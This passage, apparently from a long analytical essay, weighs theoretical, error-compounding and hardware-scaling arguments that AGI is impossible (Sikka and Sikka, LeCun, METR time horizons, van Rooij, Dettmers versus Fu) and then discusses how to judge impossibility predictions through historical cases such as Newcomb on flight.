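To turn this into a theorem, Sikka and Sikka cite Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when given more time. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task of n³ steps or more, where n is less than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They say the same of agents, language models that carry out tasks with some independence.

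The paper's own measurement is a problem for this argument. If the prompt has 17 tokens, n is at most 16, so n³ is at most 4,096, while the model performed 109 billion operations. Nearly all of those came from using its 3.2 billion parameters for each of the 17 tokens, work that N² × d leaves out. At 6.4 billion operations per token, n³ doesn't exceed the model's total until n passes 80,000. A shortage of operations therefore can't be why the model gets small cubic tasks wrong, though having enough operations doesn't mean it uses them well.

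For larger tasks, the main problem with the argument is that it compares the computing needed for the whole task with the computing done in a single pass. One of its examples is listing every string of a given length. There are 1,024 strings of ten letters that use only A and B, and a model that lists them all makes a new pass for every token it writes, so the amount of computing grows with the length of the answer.

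Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, overcome the limit. Their first reason is that each pass is still as restricted as before. But the theorems on written steps show that this doesn't restrict the whole calculation in the same way, since a long calculation can consist entirely of easy steps. Their second reason is that developers allow far too few tokens for many complex tasks, which is often true. They mention the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another. With 20 discs it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and few models could write them all out. But a model with access to a computer can write a short program that prints every move in seconds.

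They concede that their result concerns individual language models, and that several working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". They also mention combining a language model with other kinds of software as a promising remedy. Many agents already work this way, so the theorem covers far fewer systems than the paper's conclusion about agents does.

Sikka and Sikka also claim that one agent generally can't check another's work, because checking a task that takes n³ steps takes at least n³ steps too. One of their own examples, matrix multiplication, is a counterexample. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds showed how to check the answer with far fewer. The checker multiplies the second table by a random list of 1,000 zeros and ones, then multiplies the first table by the result. It compares this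 with the claimed answer multiplied by the same random list. This takes about three million multiplications and catches a wrong answer at least half the time. After twenty repetitions with new random lists, the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million.

Their other example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which would mean comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. This assumes the checker uses no shortcuts. Using shortcuts, mathematicians proved in 2006 that a route through 85,900 points was the shortest possible.

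*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) proves, with an argument like the one for the halting problem, that every language model must answer some questions wrongly. The paper acknowledges that the proof doesn't explain wrong answers to questions within a model's abilities, which are the ones most users care about. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that there will always be errors but argues that developers can make them extremely rare.

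### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against language models, which he has made in talks since 2023, is that every token has some chance of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones. If each token is right with probability 0.99, an answer of 100 tokens is right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and an answer of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. He concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

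The result depends heavily on the error rate. With one error in 100,000 tokens instead of one in 100, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 99 per cent of the time. The result also depends on the assumptions that a mistake is permanent and that errors are independent.

The effect of errors on a long task depends on whether they can be corrected. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, and a 20 per cent chance of correcting the mistake at each step after that, it will be off course about 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2), or 4.8 per cent, of the time over a long task. It therefore finishes correctly about 95 per cent of the time, whether the task has 1,000 steps or a million. This calculation applies to a programming mistake that shows up in a test, but not to an email sent to the wrong customer, which can't be undone.

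The best evidence on whether failures are independent comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. It times human experts on a set of tasks and runs each agent six times on every task. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it is likely to complete half the time. If failures were independent bad luck, the six runs on a task of about that length would all succeed or all fail only about 3 per cent of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Whether it failed depended mostly on the task, as it would if the agent had the skill for some tasks and lacked it for others.

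### Half-lives

The early data nevertheless fitted LeCun's formula quite well. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) analysed METR's first results, in which agents seemed to have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared this to radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

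Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, meaning it succeeded half the time on tasks of that length. Ord's formula predicted 80 per cent success on tasks of up to 19 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. For 99 per cent success, the formula gives only 51 seconds. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from mistakes.

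But a failure rate that is constant within a task can still fall from one model to the next. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On Ord's formula, the chance of failure per minute of human work fell from about 16 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The later figure is rough, since METR's interval for the 12-hour horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the early rise in horizons was easier to achieve than it looks.

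Some of the improvement seems to come from recovering better from mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined failed attempts by GPT-4 and a later model, and found that the newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus says he thinks much of the recent gain comes from tools such as programs that run and check code, and that this supports his view that neural networks need help from symbolic software. Even if the gain does come from such tools, it shows that digital systems containing a language model can reduce their errors.

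Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task, and found that the rate fell for every model. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), changing his mind about the constant rate. He noted that the rate fell even faster for humans, so people keep more of their success rate than models do on very long tasks.

However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling failure rate can be misleading. An agent might attempt 100 hard tasks, with a 50 per cent chance of failing each hour, and 100 easy ones, with a 10 per cent chance. In the first hour it would fail 60 of the 200, or 30 per cent. In the second hour it would fail 25 of the remaining 50 hard tasks and 9 of the remaining 90 easy ones, or 24 per cent overall. The overall rate falls because more of the hard tasks have dropped out,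 even though the rate for each task is constant.

Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to separate the two explanations. In METR's older data, the results for the five most advanced models are evidence against a failure rate that stays constant or falls during a task. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained its human times. These findings rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and Zhao suggests testing the same task at several lengths.

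*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models and found that the success rate fell by a constant proportion per step in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models were almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. So errors multiply on some tasks, and a test at one length may be a poor guide to performance at a longer one.

### How far the task-length results reach

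METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. Agents do worse on messier work. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99 per cent success because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. Ord points out that two curves that fit the existing data about equally well imply 99 per cent horizons that differ 20-fold. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR itself admits very few tasks penalise mistakes. This matters for LeCun's argument because agents can recover much more easily from mistakes that do no lasting damage.

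Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length would square the success rate, so October's 46 per cent would fall to about 21. It fell only to 35, though the longer tasks may have been of easier kinds. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) calculates that, at 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

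METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some tasks remains exponential, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The AI's failure to design useful evaluations looks more like poor judgement than an accumulation of small mistakes.

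LeCun still thinks that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta to start AMI Labs, which works on world models. These are neural networks that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings and use the predictions to plan. His argument was always about one way of producing answers, and the alternative he is working on also runs on digital computers.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

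In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a proof about learning. They imagined an engineer who wants a program that matches human behaviour noticeably better than chance. The engineer has ideal access to examples of what people do in various situations and may use any learning method. They argued that finding such a program is intractable, meaning that the time required grows too fast for any realistic computer, and that building human-like AI by learning from data is therefore impossible in practice. Since the proof allows any learning method, it would apply to far more than transformers.

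Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that although the informal argument is about human behaviour, the proof allows examples from any source that a computer could sample quickly. Some of these sources are hopeless to learn from, such as one where the situations are messages and the "behaviour" is their encrypted versions under a secret key. A method that learned from every such source would have to break good ciphers. AI developers only need a method that learns from people, and the proof doesn't show that people are as hard to predict as a cipher.

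There is some evidence that they aren't. Language models have learned from examples to predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that writing is only a small part of what people do. Children also learn much of human behaviour from examples, though they start with whatever evolution gave them.

Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove theorems about it. They would also have to account for the built-in biases of particular learning systems, such as convolution in vision networks, because these make some things much easier to learn than others. He accepts that nobody has proved the opposite either, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

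## The argument that hardware progress is ending

Some critics base their case on computer speed, unlike those who rely on theorems about neural networks, which hold however fast computers become. Tim Dettmers gives the fullest recent version of this argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He argues that graphics processors, the chips that train and run most current AI, have almost stopped improving, that AI can't progress for long without better ones, and that AGI will therefore never arrive. Dan Fu, another computer scientist, replied within about a week that existing chips can still do much more.

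The two men later debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its models openly. He works on models that can run on a few chips, and his essay predicts trouble for companies that have spent heavily on hardware. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at Together AI, which rents out AI computing and writes software to make chips run faster. Together AI gains if customers believe software can get much more out of existing chips.

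Dettmers considers AI useful. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text. He also disclosed that an AI model had written over 95 per cent of his essay on AGI from his dictation.

### What the argument assumes

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Moving data costs more than computing with it, and the gap is growing | Measurement |
| Linear progress needs exponential resources | Generalisation from measurements in several fields |
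| Graphics processors peaked in performance per cost around 2018 and have since gained only one-off features | Measurement |
| No important features are left to add | Forecast |
| AI has one or two years of scaling left | Forecast, which runs to the end of 2027 |
| AGI must be able to do physical work | Definition |

Scaling here means improving AI by using more computing power. Dettmers presents all six premises with about the same confidence, although the evidence for them varies widely.

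### Moving data

The first premise is sound. Most processors have several levels of cache, all made with the same technology. The smallest typically responds in about 5 clock cycles, while the largest takes 40 or more. Dettmers points out that larger caches are slower because their data is further from the circuits that need it.

Smaller transistors also help memory less than they help arithmetic. When the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC moved from its 5-nanometre process to the main version of its 3-nanometre one, it fitted about 1.6 times as much logic into the same area, but a cell of cache memory stayed the same size. Its 2-nanometre process made that memory only slightly denser.

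The memory outside the processor has improved more unevenly. In StationLM's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, Reiner Pope, who runs a chip start-up, says high-bandwidth memory is "not getting hugely better". But Nvidia puts the memory bandwidth of its Rubin chip at about 22,000 gigabytes a second, 2.75 times that of its predecessor, the B200. Rubin's 16-bit arithmetic is only 1.8 times as fast as the B200's, so memory bandwidth increased more than arithmetic speed at that precision.

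Dettmers also claims that the transformer is close to physically optimal, so new designs will bring very little improvement. He gives no calculation of the optimum, which makes this hard to check. One alternative, the state-space model, carries forward a summary of fixed size, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. He considers such designs minor variations on the transformer, but according to the podcast's description they are already appearing in real systems.

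### Idle chips

Fu's main reply is that AI developers waste most of their chips' speed. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), a summary of his post, reports that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, use about 20 per cent of a chip's peak speed for useful arithmetic. This share, called utilisation, is often below 10 per cent when models answer users.

DeepSeek published enough information to check the training figure. Its model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It used 2.66 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. Utilisation was therefore 35 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak (989 trillion) and 17 per cent of its 8-bit peak (1,979 trillion).

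Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* gives a figure of about 37 per cent. Most of the difference from Fu's figure probably comes from the choice of peak. Fu's lower figure is fairer because DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers.

Even so, a developer using 20 per cent of its hardware's peak capacity can gain at most a factor of five from better software. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so reaching full capacity, which no software does, would supply about one more year of growth.

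The potential gain looks larger when models answer users, since going from 5 per cent to full speed would be a 20-fold increase. But many of those chips are idle because they are waiting for memory, which is Dettmers's complaint. He writes that a manufacturer could easily put far more arithmetic on a chip, but the extra speed would be useless without the memory to supply it. Low utilisation therefore supports Fu's case only where software can reduce the waiting, as it does by handling many people's requests together.

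Some waste is a business decision. In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Trask compares spending $100 million to train a model in three months with spending $10 million to train it in eight. A company that fears losing its users and staff to a rival may sensibly choose the faster option. If chips became scarcer or the race slowed, companies would have more reason to save the extra $90 million.

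Fu also calls today's models a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older chips and hadn't yet used clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones. On this view, Dettmers was judging 2025 hardware by models trained on earlier hardware.

### Chips since 2018

Dettmers says that graphics processors peaked around 2018 and that one-off features kept them improving afterward. He lists 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once), high-bandwidth memory, a unit for copying blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. But half of these features arrived before the supposed peak. Nvidia's P100 had fast 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and its V100 had Tensor Cores in 2017.

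One way to test the premise without counting these features is to compare how much ordinary 32-bit arithmetic Nvidia's gaming cards can do per dollar at their launch prices.

| Card | Year | Trillion operations per second | Launch price | Billion operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | 11.3 | $699 | 16 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 2018 | 13.4 | $999 | 13 |
| RTX 3080 | 2020 | 29.8 | $699 | 43 |
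| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 82.6 | $1,599 | 52 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 104.8 | $1,999 | 52 |

Performance per dollar more than tripled between 2017 and 2022, so it didn't peak in 2018. The jump in 2020 somewhat exaggerates the gain, because Nvidia let circuits that had handled only whole numbers do floating-point arithmetic too, and programs often still need those circuits for whole numbers. Performance per dollar did not improve between 2022 and 2025. At the RTX 5090's recent average price of about $5,000, it drops to 21 gigaflops per dollar, about half what the RTX 3080 offered at launch in 2020.

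Gains in energy efficiency have slowed similarly in data-centre chips. Nvidia's V100 did 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 300 watts in 2017. Rubin is 32 times as fast but, going by its reported power use, does only about four times the work per joule, a gain of roughly 17 per cent a year. It does slightly less 16-bit work per joule than the 1,000-watt B200, though with 4-bit numbers it is about 1.7 times as efficient.

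So Dettmers is wrong about 2018 but largely right that recent gains depend on shorter numbers. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, which gives the manufacturer's own figures, reports that training a 405-billion-parameter Llama model was 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and that peak speed for answering users was three times as high. It also reports that converting a finished model, DeepSeek-R1, to 4 bits changed its scores on most tests by about a percentage point.

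Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, but engineers can do only two more before each number is a single bit. Dettmers concluded from his research on number formats that any further improvement will involve a trade-off, such as saving memory but computing more slowly.

Others in the industry share some of Dettmers's pessimism. *Moore's Law, AI and the pace of progress* notes that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, has talked about Moore's law failing, and that the industry warns in its own roadmap of a minimum useful size for transistors. Conventional chips are still far from their estimated limits on energy efficiency, but that doesn't refute Dettmers. As Forethought accepts, diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches such limits.

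Companies can also get more computing power by making more chips, even if the chips don't improve. Forethought treats chip production and chip technology as separate sources of growth, and suggests that AI and robots could eventually speed up both. Dettmers doubts that even a superintelligence would much accelerate the development and manufacture of high-bandwidth memory.

### The cost of steady progress

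Good evidence from AI supports the premise that linear progress needs exponential resources. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text fell by about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, halving the error takes about a million times as much computing.

Dettmers gives two general reasons. The first is that resources take up space, so bringing more of them together in one place gets harder. The second is that new ideas in an established field mostly refine old ones, so each adds less. He points to physics, where experiments costing billions of dollars haven't revealed what dark matter is.

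Whether progress counts as linear depends on how people measure it, though. METR's 50 per cent time horizon, for example, rose 180-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. That rise looks exponential, but it looks linear when counted in doublings, since there were about seven and a half at a fairly steady pace. The premise also leaves open how useful each step is.

Dettmers then argues that better chips used to offset the exponential cost, so developers spent roughly linear amounts for linear progress. Now that chips have stopped improving, he says, developers face exponential costs. But costs were already growing exponentially while chips were improving. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

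Better chips have never supplied most of the growth in AI training compute. Epoch has estimated that AI chips gained about 30 per cent in performance per dollar each year. If training needs 4.5 times as much computing every year and chips improve at that rate, a factor of about 3.5 has to come from bigger budgets, longer training and lower-precision arithmetic. If chips stopped improving completely, those sources would have to supply the full factor of 4.5, which would make scaling more expensive but wouldn't be a new kind of problem.

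Dettmers called the improvements from scaling in 2025 unimpressive and suggested that AI might be reaching a plateau. The results since then count against a plateau. The best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, rose from 154.7 in December 2025 (according to a 2026 Epoch data insight on GPT-4's lead on the index) to 167 in September 2026 (according to *GPT-6 Astra*, Epoch's page about OpenAI's newest model). That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend of 14 since September 2024.

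These results don't refute the premise about costs, because spending rose steeply too. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Most of the chips they are buying will run models for users rather than train them, and better methods also contributed to the gains, so nobody can say how many of the 12 points came from the extra spending.

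If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would reach about $7 trillion a year by 2030, nearly a quarter of the present output of the United States economy. Spending will have to level off unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. This part of Dettmers's argument holds even if chips keep improving at their recent pace.

Progress would then slow but not stop. If the world bought the same amount of computing every year and the old chips kept working, the total would grow from one year's worth to ten in nine years, and to a hundred in another 90.

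### How much scaling is left

In December 2025 Dettmers wrote that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left" before further improvements became physically infeasible. He also expected that in 2026 or 2027 engineers would run out of ways to improve how they connect chips within racks and data centres.

The best independent support for those dates comes from Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who in 2024 modelled how data moves during training. A network learns through a series of updates, each of which depends on the one before. If a three-month run needs 20 million updates, each can take at most 0.4 seconds, and in that time the data has to pass through every layer of the network and back. Adding more chips reduces the arithmetic each chip does per update, but it doesn't reduce the delays in sending results between chips.

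Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that for three-month training runs, utilisation would start to fall significantly above about 10^28 operations. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they would reach 10^28 around the middle of 2027, which is inside Dettmers's window.

But they predict only lower efficiency at that point. They estimate that training becomes infeasible at about 10^31 operations, a thousand times larger. They also wrote that developers could go much further by learning to process more text in each update, or by using networks with fewer but wider layers. Much of the obstacle therefore comes from how the networks are designed.

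Power is a less immediate limit than it may seem. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest site in operation, at about 946 megawatts. If a site with that much power used only Rubin chips, running at 30 per cent of their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, it could do about 1.5 × 10^28 operations in three months.

In 2024 Epoch projected that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip supply as the tightest constraints. On the same assumptions as before, such a run would take about 12 gigawatts for three months. That is roughly 2.5 per cent of average electricity use in the United States, which is a huge amount for one project but physically possible. High-bandwidth memory for the chips may be harder to get, since AI already uses most of the world's supply. Epoch did not predict whether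 companies would choose to pay for such a run.

They may not want to. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recounts how OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, the very large model that did best in the imitation game. OpenAI released it in February 2025, announced two months later that it would remove the model from its service for developers, and did so in July.

GPT-4.5 is an example of a model whose size didn't justify its cost. Developers still used more computing, but they put more of it into reinforcement learning and into letting models write long chains of reasoning. Chip makers had similarly added more cores when clock speeds stalled. Dettmers's deadline, which hasn't passed yet, could therefore turn out to be right for ever larger single training runs but wrong for AI as a whole.

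### Progress without better chips

Dettmers's own work contains some of the best evidence that AI can improve on existing hardware. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes how he started with a small open model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. He found that the model often failed because it miscopied function names. Its score rose to 7 per cent when he added a program that looked up the nearest real name, to 14 per cent when he made sure that its commands always had a proper ending, and to 24 per cent after similar repairs. GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 25 per cent with the software of the time.

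His group then needed examples to train a better model and had only 32 graphics processors. They gave an existing model working software, told it falsely that the software had a fault, and kept its attempted repairs. Many of these were sensible improvements, and the group found they worked well as training examples. Producing 7,000 examples from one collection of code took the equivalent of 19 days on a single processor. On that code, a model trained on the examples performed as well as the model that had generated them.

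This shows that good ideas can still make a large difference at low cost. It doesn't show that scale is unnecessary, because the company that made the teacher had spent much more to train it. In his essay on AGI, Dettmers similarly notes that two small Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have come close to the best models with far fewer resources, and he warns that the giant data centres could become a liability.

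If he is right about that, the end of better hardware would hurt the companies that own the data centres more than it would hurt AI. To conclude that AGI will never happen, he also needs his claim that ideas are running out. His evidence is that most new ideas in a field are refinements of old ones. But small refinements can add up, and his own project depended on an idea he called slightly wacky.

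### Physical work

Dettmers complains that people in the San Francisco Bay Area who predict AGI leave physical tasks out of the definition. He includes them because he thinks a machine that can do everything people do must be able to do physical work.

He then argues that robots will have only a limited effect. Robots learn from data much as language models do, but data about the physical world is expensive to collect. Factories already use specialised machines that are faster and more precise than any general-purpose robot, and he thinks most of the remaining tasks aren't worth automating. For example, nobody has worked out how to get a robot to sew sleeves onto a T-shirt, but he considers this problem economically unimportant in most cases. He would also rather spend two minutes unloading his own dishwasher than have a robot do it.

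The high cost of data is a serious obstacle. The rest of this argument is about what people will pay for, not what machines can do. The T-shirt is an odd example of unimportant work, since tens of millions of people make clothes for a living.

Dettmers's wide definition of AGI, which includes physical tasks, makes it easier to argue that AGI won't happen, but it makes the conclusion less interesting. Under this definition, a machine that could do every desk job but couldn't do plumbing wouldn't count as AGI, yet most of the people he is arguing with would still say they had been right. He concludes that AGI "as commonly conceived" won't happen, but by his own account the common conception excludes physical tasks.

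### His earlier forecasts

Dettmers has predicted before that hardware progress would soon reach a limit. In 2015 he estimated that running the brain's algorithms would take at least 10^21 operations a second, and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century.

He went further in an online comment written no later than 2021. He listed physical limits such as the size of atoms, how much heat a surface can shed, the speed of light and the slowness of larger memories, and expected computers to reach all of them "within a couple of years". He predicted that AI would then still be very far short of human abilities and that models would not improve much more. He thought another hundredfold increase in capability was realistic and called anything beyond that "just wishful thinking".

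He didn't say how he measured capability. If he meant single chips, the hundredfold allowance has held up so far. Nvidia's best AI chip was about 13 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic in 2026 as in 2020, and a little over 100 times as fast comparing 4-bit arithmetic in 2026 with 16-bit in 2020. But the computing used to train a leading model grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025, mostly because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer. Models improved greatly over the same period. He was too pessimistic about AI because he didn't allow for how much companies would spend on it.

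*Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1* forecasts a later slowdown. It predicts that the methods behind recent progress will follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and that those still advancing will probably stagnate within ten years. This forecast is hard to test early because the first half of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth.

Chips are improving more slowly than they were, so Dettmers's new forecast could still be right despite his earlier mistake. But that mistake is a good reason to give his dates less weight than his measurements.

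His old estimate for the brain could also be compared with real machines. At peak speed, a 100-megawatt data centre full of Rubin chips slightly exceeds his figure on 4-bit numbers and reaches about a sixth of it on 16-bit ones. He could fairly object that peak speeds ignore the movement of data, and he had said that his estimate was probably too low. In the 2025 essay he doesn't estimate how much computing AGI would need, so even if he is right that computing power will soon stop growing, he hasn't shown that it will stop short of what AGI requires.

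## How to judge a prediction that a whole class of machines will fail

Dettmers gave dates for his forecast about scaling, so people can check it by waiting. Most claims that digital machines will always fail have no date, so waiting can never confirm them. Readers can still examine the evidence for the premise that the hardware limits are permanent, and identify which machines and tasks the claim covers.

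### Laws, theorems and surveys

Perpetual motion machines are the clearest example of a class of machines that will always fail. Suppose a water wheel drives a pump that lifts the water back to the top of the wheel. When 100 kilograms of water falls 2 metres, it gives up about 1,960 joules. Lifting it again takes the same amount, so nothing is left over to grind corn, and friction soon stops the wheel. A better pump would only make it stop later. The law of conservation of energy holds for any arrangement of wheels, weights and magnets, so nobody has to examine the design to know that it will fail. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats the law as a prediction that every such machine will fail.

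The French Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, decades before physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s. It also stopped accepting solutions to three ancient geometry problems (squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting any angle), which mathematicians didn't finish proving impossible until 1882. The academy was right about all four. It had some mechanics to go on, but it relied heavily on a long record of failed attempts.

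The American astronomer Simon Newcomb also had a long record of failures to support his prediction, and he was wrong. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he argued that a flying machine able to carry a man would require "some new metal or some new force". In a second essay, which Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, he suggested that flight might belong with the three geometry problems. He thought it as well demonstrated as any physical fact that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces would carry people long distances through the air. He reprinted the essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

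Eight weeks after the October essay, the Wright brothers flew a petrol-powered machine made of wood, cloth and steel wire. By 1905 they had flown 39 kilometres without landing.

Newcomb's main argument used a real law. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. So a tiny machine might carry a button around a room, but larger and larger copies would eventually fail to lift themselves. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that inventors could avoid this by changing the design as they enlarged it. Newcomb agreed, and said he was applying the law only to machines built on the same model.

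Even for those machines, the law doesn't rule out flight. The lift on a wing grows with the square of its speed, so a machine with every dimension doubled, which weighs eight times as much, can stay up by flying 41 per cent faster. In 1901 Newcomb had also asked for a metal so light and stiff that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton and not bend. An aluminium sheet that size weighs about 1.1 tonnes, but it bends far too easily. The Wrights got stiffness from the arrangement of the parts, placing one wing above the other and joining them with struts and diagonal wires, as engineers do in bridges.

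To rule out every combination of known materials, Newcomb needed an argument that covered them all, as the conservation of energy does. He had examined a few designs and noted that other people's attempts had failed. Such a survey can lead to the right answer, as it did in 1775, but it can't establish whether the next design will fail.

### Which machines the claim covers

Mathematicians proved that nobody can trisect every angle with a compass and an unmarked ruler. Two marks on the ruler make it possible, by a method that goes back to Archimedes. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem specifies the tools. Critics of AI are often less careful to specify which machines their claims cover.

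Suppose a critic claims that language models will never reliably multiply two 20-digit numbers. Three years later a company tests its system on 1,000 such problems, and the system gets them all right by writing a line of code and running it on an ordinary processor. The critic says the processor did the multiplication, while the company says its customers type a question to a language model and get the right answer.

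| What "language model" meant in the claim | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| The network alone, answering at once | Nothing, because the system didn't answer this way |
| The network alone, writing out its working | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Any system that contains the network | The claim was false |

If the critic never chose a row, neither side has to lose the argument. The critic can warn people that AI will fail at arithmetic, then fall back on the first row whenever a system succeeds. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten agreed that language models are intrinsically limited but thought that "current AIs are no longer LLMs". This may be a reasonable way to use the term, but anyone who adopts it can infer little about how far current AIs can go from the limits of language models.

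The company can cheat in the opposite direction by crediting the network with whatever the whole system does, including the work of added software and of staff who correct the answers. The chess-playing Automaton that Poe investigated won because a person hidden inside it chose the moves.

The critic's reason for expecting failure often helps to settle the dispute. If the critic argued that a network does a fixed amount of work in each pass, that limit doesn't apply to the processor. The claim may then be true of the network, but it gives customers no reason to expect wrong answers. If the critic argued that a machine can't recognise when a question calls for multiplication, the processor doesn't help with that, and the critic was wrong.

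Suppose a machine succeeds at a task with the help of a new analog chip, and someone says that digital machines still can't do the task. Engineers can test the claim by replacing the chip with a digital simulation of it. If the machine still succeeds, even if more slowly, the claim is false.

### Counting the barriers that fell

Turing complained that his critics were generalising from the few small machines they had seen. The same complaint can be made against the common optimistic argument that AI will pass its next barrier because it passed a few famous earlier ones.

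In 1901, Newcomb similarly objected that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" was not a sound inference about a wonder that people had long sought and never found. His objection was correct, even though he was wrong about flight.

Laplace's rule of succession puts a number on this kind of reasoning. If s out of n past cases were successes, the rule gives the chance that the next one will be a success as

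(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that a short run of successes doesn't produce certainty. Suppose someone remembers 12 barriers, 9 of which fell. Under the rule, the chance that the next one falls is 10/14, or 71 per cent. If a historian then finds 6 forgotten barriers, all of which held, the record becomes 9 out of 18 and the chance drops to 10/20, or 50 per cent.

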